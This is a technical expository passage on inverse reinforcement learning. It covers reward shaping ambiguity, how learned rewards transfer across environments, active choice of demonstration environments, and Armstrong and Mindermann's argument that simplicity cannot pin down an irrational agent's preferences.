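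They also require a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. A game piece that alternates between black and white squares does not meet this requirement. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every black one leaves the piece's behaviour unchanged.

A state-only reward is simple in a different way from a small one, and the two kinds of simplicity can conflict. Suppose the true reward in the two-state task is 1 on the right and 0 on the left, whatever the agent does. Subtracting the average gives entries of −0.5 and 0.5, with a sum of squares of 1. But shaping can lower the sum to 0.45:

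| | Left, stay | Left, move | Right, stay | Right, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, minus its average | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent reward with the smallest sum of squares | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.02 |

A squared penalty therefore turns a preference between places into a preference between actions. If the two controls are then swapped, so that "stay" sends the agent across and "move" keeps it where it is, an agent with the true reward still goes right and earns 9 in total on the original scale, but an agent with the smaller reward presses "move" on the left forever and earns nothing.

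Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also fail. In the original version of the task, the trip is penalised. Under a state-only reward, the log-odds of heading right, or staying there, are the same in both states, because the two choices differ only in where they lead. With β = 1, the expert's log-odds are 1.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour. AIRL's success supports using a restriction that matches the form of the true reward, but someone has to know that form in advance.

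### Learning from more than one environment

The theorems about two experts assume perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that these theorems can badly mislead someone who has only demonstrations. Its example has two states, 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability slightly.

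The rank condition holds however slight that increase is. But the first expert acts completely at random, since its actions have no effect, and the second expert does almost the same. A reward of −1 in state 1 fits the first expert perfectly and the second nearly so. In a third environment, state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can choose whether to go there. With the true reward, the soft-optimal agent goes with probability 0.79 at each step. With the reversed reward the probability is 0.04, and the agent falls 4.81 short of the best attainable return, including the entropy term. (The printed definition gives the choice to an agent in state 1 instead, but the shortfall would then be only about 1.1.)

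A penalty on absolute values or squares cannot distinguish a reward from its negative, since both have the same size. But a penalised learner would choose a reward close to zero here, because the zero reward fits almost as well as either. In the third environment, an agent with the zero reward acts at random and falls only 0.18 short. This is the best case for the penalty, because where the demonstrations contain almost no information, it keeps the learner from acting on a strong preference that noise could have produced.

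Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two environments differ, not only whether they do. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat set, like a line on a sheet of paper, and a second expert gives another line. The true reward lies where the lines cross, apart from the added constant. With limited data, each line widens into a band, and the closer the bands are to parallel, the larger the area where they overlap.

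The relevant angle θ is the second principal angle between the two sets of shaping terms (the first is always zero, because constants belong to both). If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the shortfall in any environment is at most a constant times

ε̂ / sin²(θ/2).

The division multiplies the error by 4 at an angle of 60 degrees and by about 365 at 6 degrees. The constant can also be very large, containing the factor e^20, or nearly 500 million, for ordinary entropy with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1. The bound covers the worst case, so it is more useful for showing what matters for transfer than for predicting the size of the error.

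A gridworld experiment agreed with the theory. Wind pushed one expert north and the other east, with a probability between 0.01 and 1 at each step. The learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert, then had to plan in a south wind, or with no wind and rearranged controls. Stronger wind during training increased the angle, and the learned reward came closer to the true one and transferred better. The algorithm limited the sum of absolute rewards to 1 throughout, so limiting the reward's size did not make up for training environments that were too similar.

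Such a bound does help with a single expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward transfers approximately to environments close to the original. Part of their bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the largest distance between any two permitted rewards. Halving the permitted range divides that part by four, provided that the true reward is still inside it. (Their 2026 paper avoids the issue for imitation: Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure errors in the weights there so that only directions that affect behaviour count.)

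### Choosing the environments

If the variety of environments matters this much, a learner should choose them carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can pick from a fixed set of environments and request demonstrations in each. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

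The method relies on the curvature of the best attainable value as the reward changes. High curvature in some direction means that a small change in the reward would visibly change the expert's behaviour. Zero curvature means that no number of demonstrations from that environment would help. The learner proceeds in two phases:

1. Request demonstrations from each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reasonably reliable.
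2. In each later round, compare the curvature of every environment with the total curvature collected so far. Request the next demonstrations where the gain is greatest, then update the reward.

After the first phase, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term for directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. This term is proportional to the square of the limit on the weights, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

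The first experiment used random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, or from one of them, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the middle column, the ten training environments were about equally different from one another. In the last column, some were near duplicates and others were unusual.

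| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy in both columns, so without varied demonstrations, the reward did not show its expected advantage in new environments. Using ten environments instead of one cut the shortfall by a factor of almost six in the evenly varied set, even without actively choosing the environments.

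A second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes. Choosing mazes actively achieved the same performance with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach, which rules out many shaped rewards.

These experiments used small environments, rewards with a known form and a simulated expert that was exactly soft-optimal. They varied the environments, not the penalty. Fu and colleagues changed the structure of the reward instead. So none of the three comparisons tests whether a stronger penalty on the reward's size, with everything else equal, makes the reward more likely to transfer.

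### Simplicity when the expert may be irrational

The failures so far have all involved crude measures of simplicity, and the results of size penalties also depend on the units of the features. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a very general measure fails when the observer does not know how rational the expert is.

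They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that takes any reward and outputs a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's deterministic policy π perfectly. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Every reward is part of a compatible pair, because some planner outputs π whatever reward it receives.

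The table lists compatible pairs for an expert in the two-state task who moves right at once and stays there.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| maximises total reward | −0.5 for moving right, 1 for staying there |
| outputs this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the expert's action in each state, 0 for the others |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the expert's action in each state, 0 for the others |
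| minimises total reward | 0.5 for moving right, −1 for staying there |

The natural way to choose is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Their proof that the three middle pairs are among the simplest has these steps:

1. Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair.
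2. Add a few lines that apply the planner to the reward. The program now outputs the policy.
3. Add a few more lines that turn the policy into one of the three middle pairs. For example, the reward "1 if this is the policy's action, otherwise 0" needs only a comparison.

So each of these pairs is at most a constant c longer than the shortest compatible pair. If the shortest takes 1,000 bits and c is 50, each takes at most 1,050. Formally, this assumes that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it can express these operations briefly.

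The last row comes from a similar step. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and takes only a few extra lines of code, so a reward and its negative are about equally simple. Observing the person in more environments would not distinguish the two, because someone who perfectly maximises R and someone who perfectly minimises −R act the same way in every environment.

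Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the middle three. They do not prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which would itself largely solve the problem. Their evidence is that a reasonable pair must include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The influence was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account has to specify by how much. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's own answers can change with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair therefore contains choices that nobody could infer from behaviour alone.

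The result about negatives is stronger because it does not need the conjecture. If an observer gives R and −R equal probability, they cancel in the average, and the observer learns nothing about which way to act. The conjecture supports the further claim that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

### Replies to the argument

The proof depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. It fails in a language that represents the true pair of planner and reward by a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but nobody could design such a language without already knowing that pair.

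A measure that includes running time looks more promising, because the planner that compares immediate rewards is slow. It has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers. But the planner that ignores the reward is not slow, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two become fast if a planner can read the program that computes the reward. It can then recognise the standard form, extract the policy and run it once.

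Penalising only the reward, as the methods in the previous sections do, makes the problem worse if the planner is unconstrained, because the zero reward is the simplest. Penalising only the planner favours planners that look at immediate rewards. Another suggestion is to require the planner and reward to be about equally complex. This rules out the three standard pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in half the states and another in the rest.

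The observer could also examine the person's decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand, who decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards explain the same call, but the programs behind them differ because one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This difference helps only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for code with labelled variables.

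People infer each other's wishes every day and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, besides a preference for simplicity, people must share assumptions about which motives are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because behaviour alone cannot establish them.

Maximum entropy IRL already makes an assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner by assuming that the expert is soft-optimal with a known β. This rules out the negative pair and the other degenerate pairs, so the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. The theorem therefore does not refute reward penalties within IRL, but it shows that no penalty on the reward could replace the assumption about the expert.

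When the assumed model of the expert is wrong, the expert's biases become part of the learned reward. Suppose someone prefers A to B but chooses B eight times in ten because it comes first on the menu. With β = 1 and no penalty, B's learned reward is 1.39 higher than A's. A squared penalty shrinks this difference towards zero but never reverses it. Villin and colleagues prove that their transfer guarantees still hold when the model of the expert is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, which is small for occasional slips and may be large for a lasting bias.

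Armstrong and Mindermann see room for assumptions weaker than soft-optimality but stronger than none at all. They single out one attempt as promising. It uses a flexible model of the planner that starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to the expert's systematic errors.
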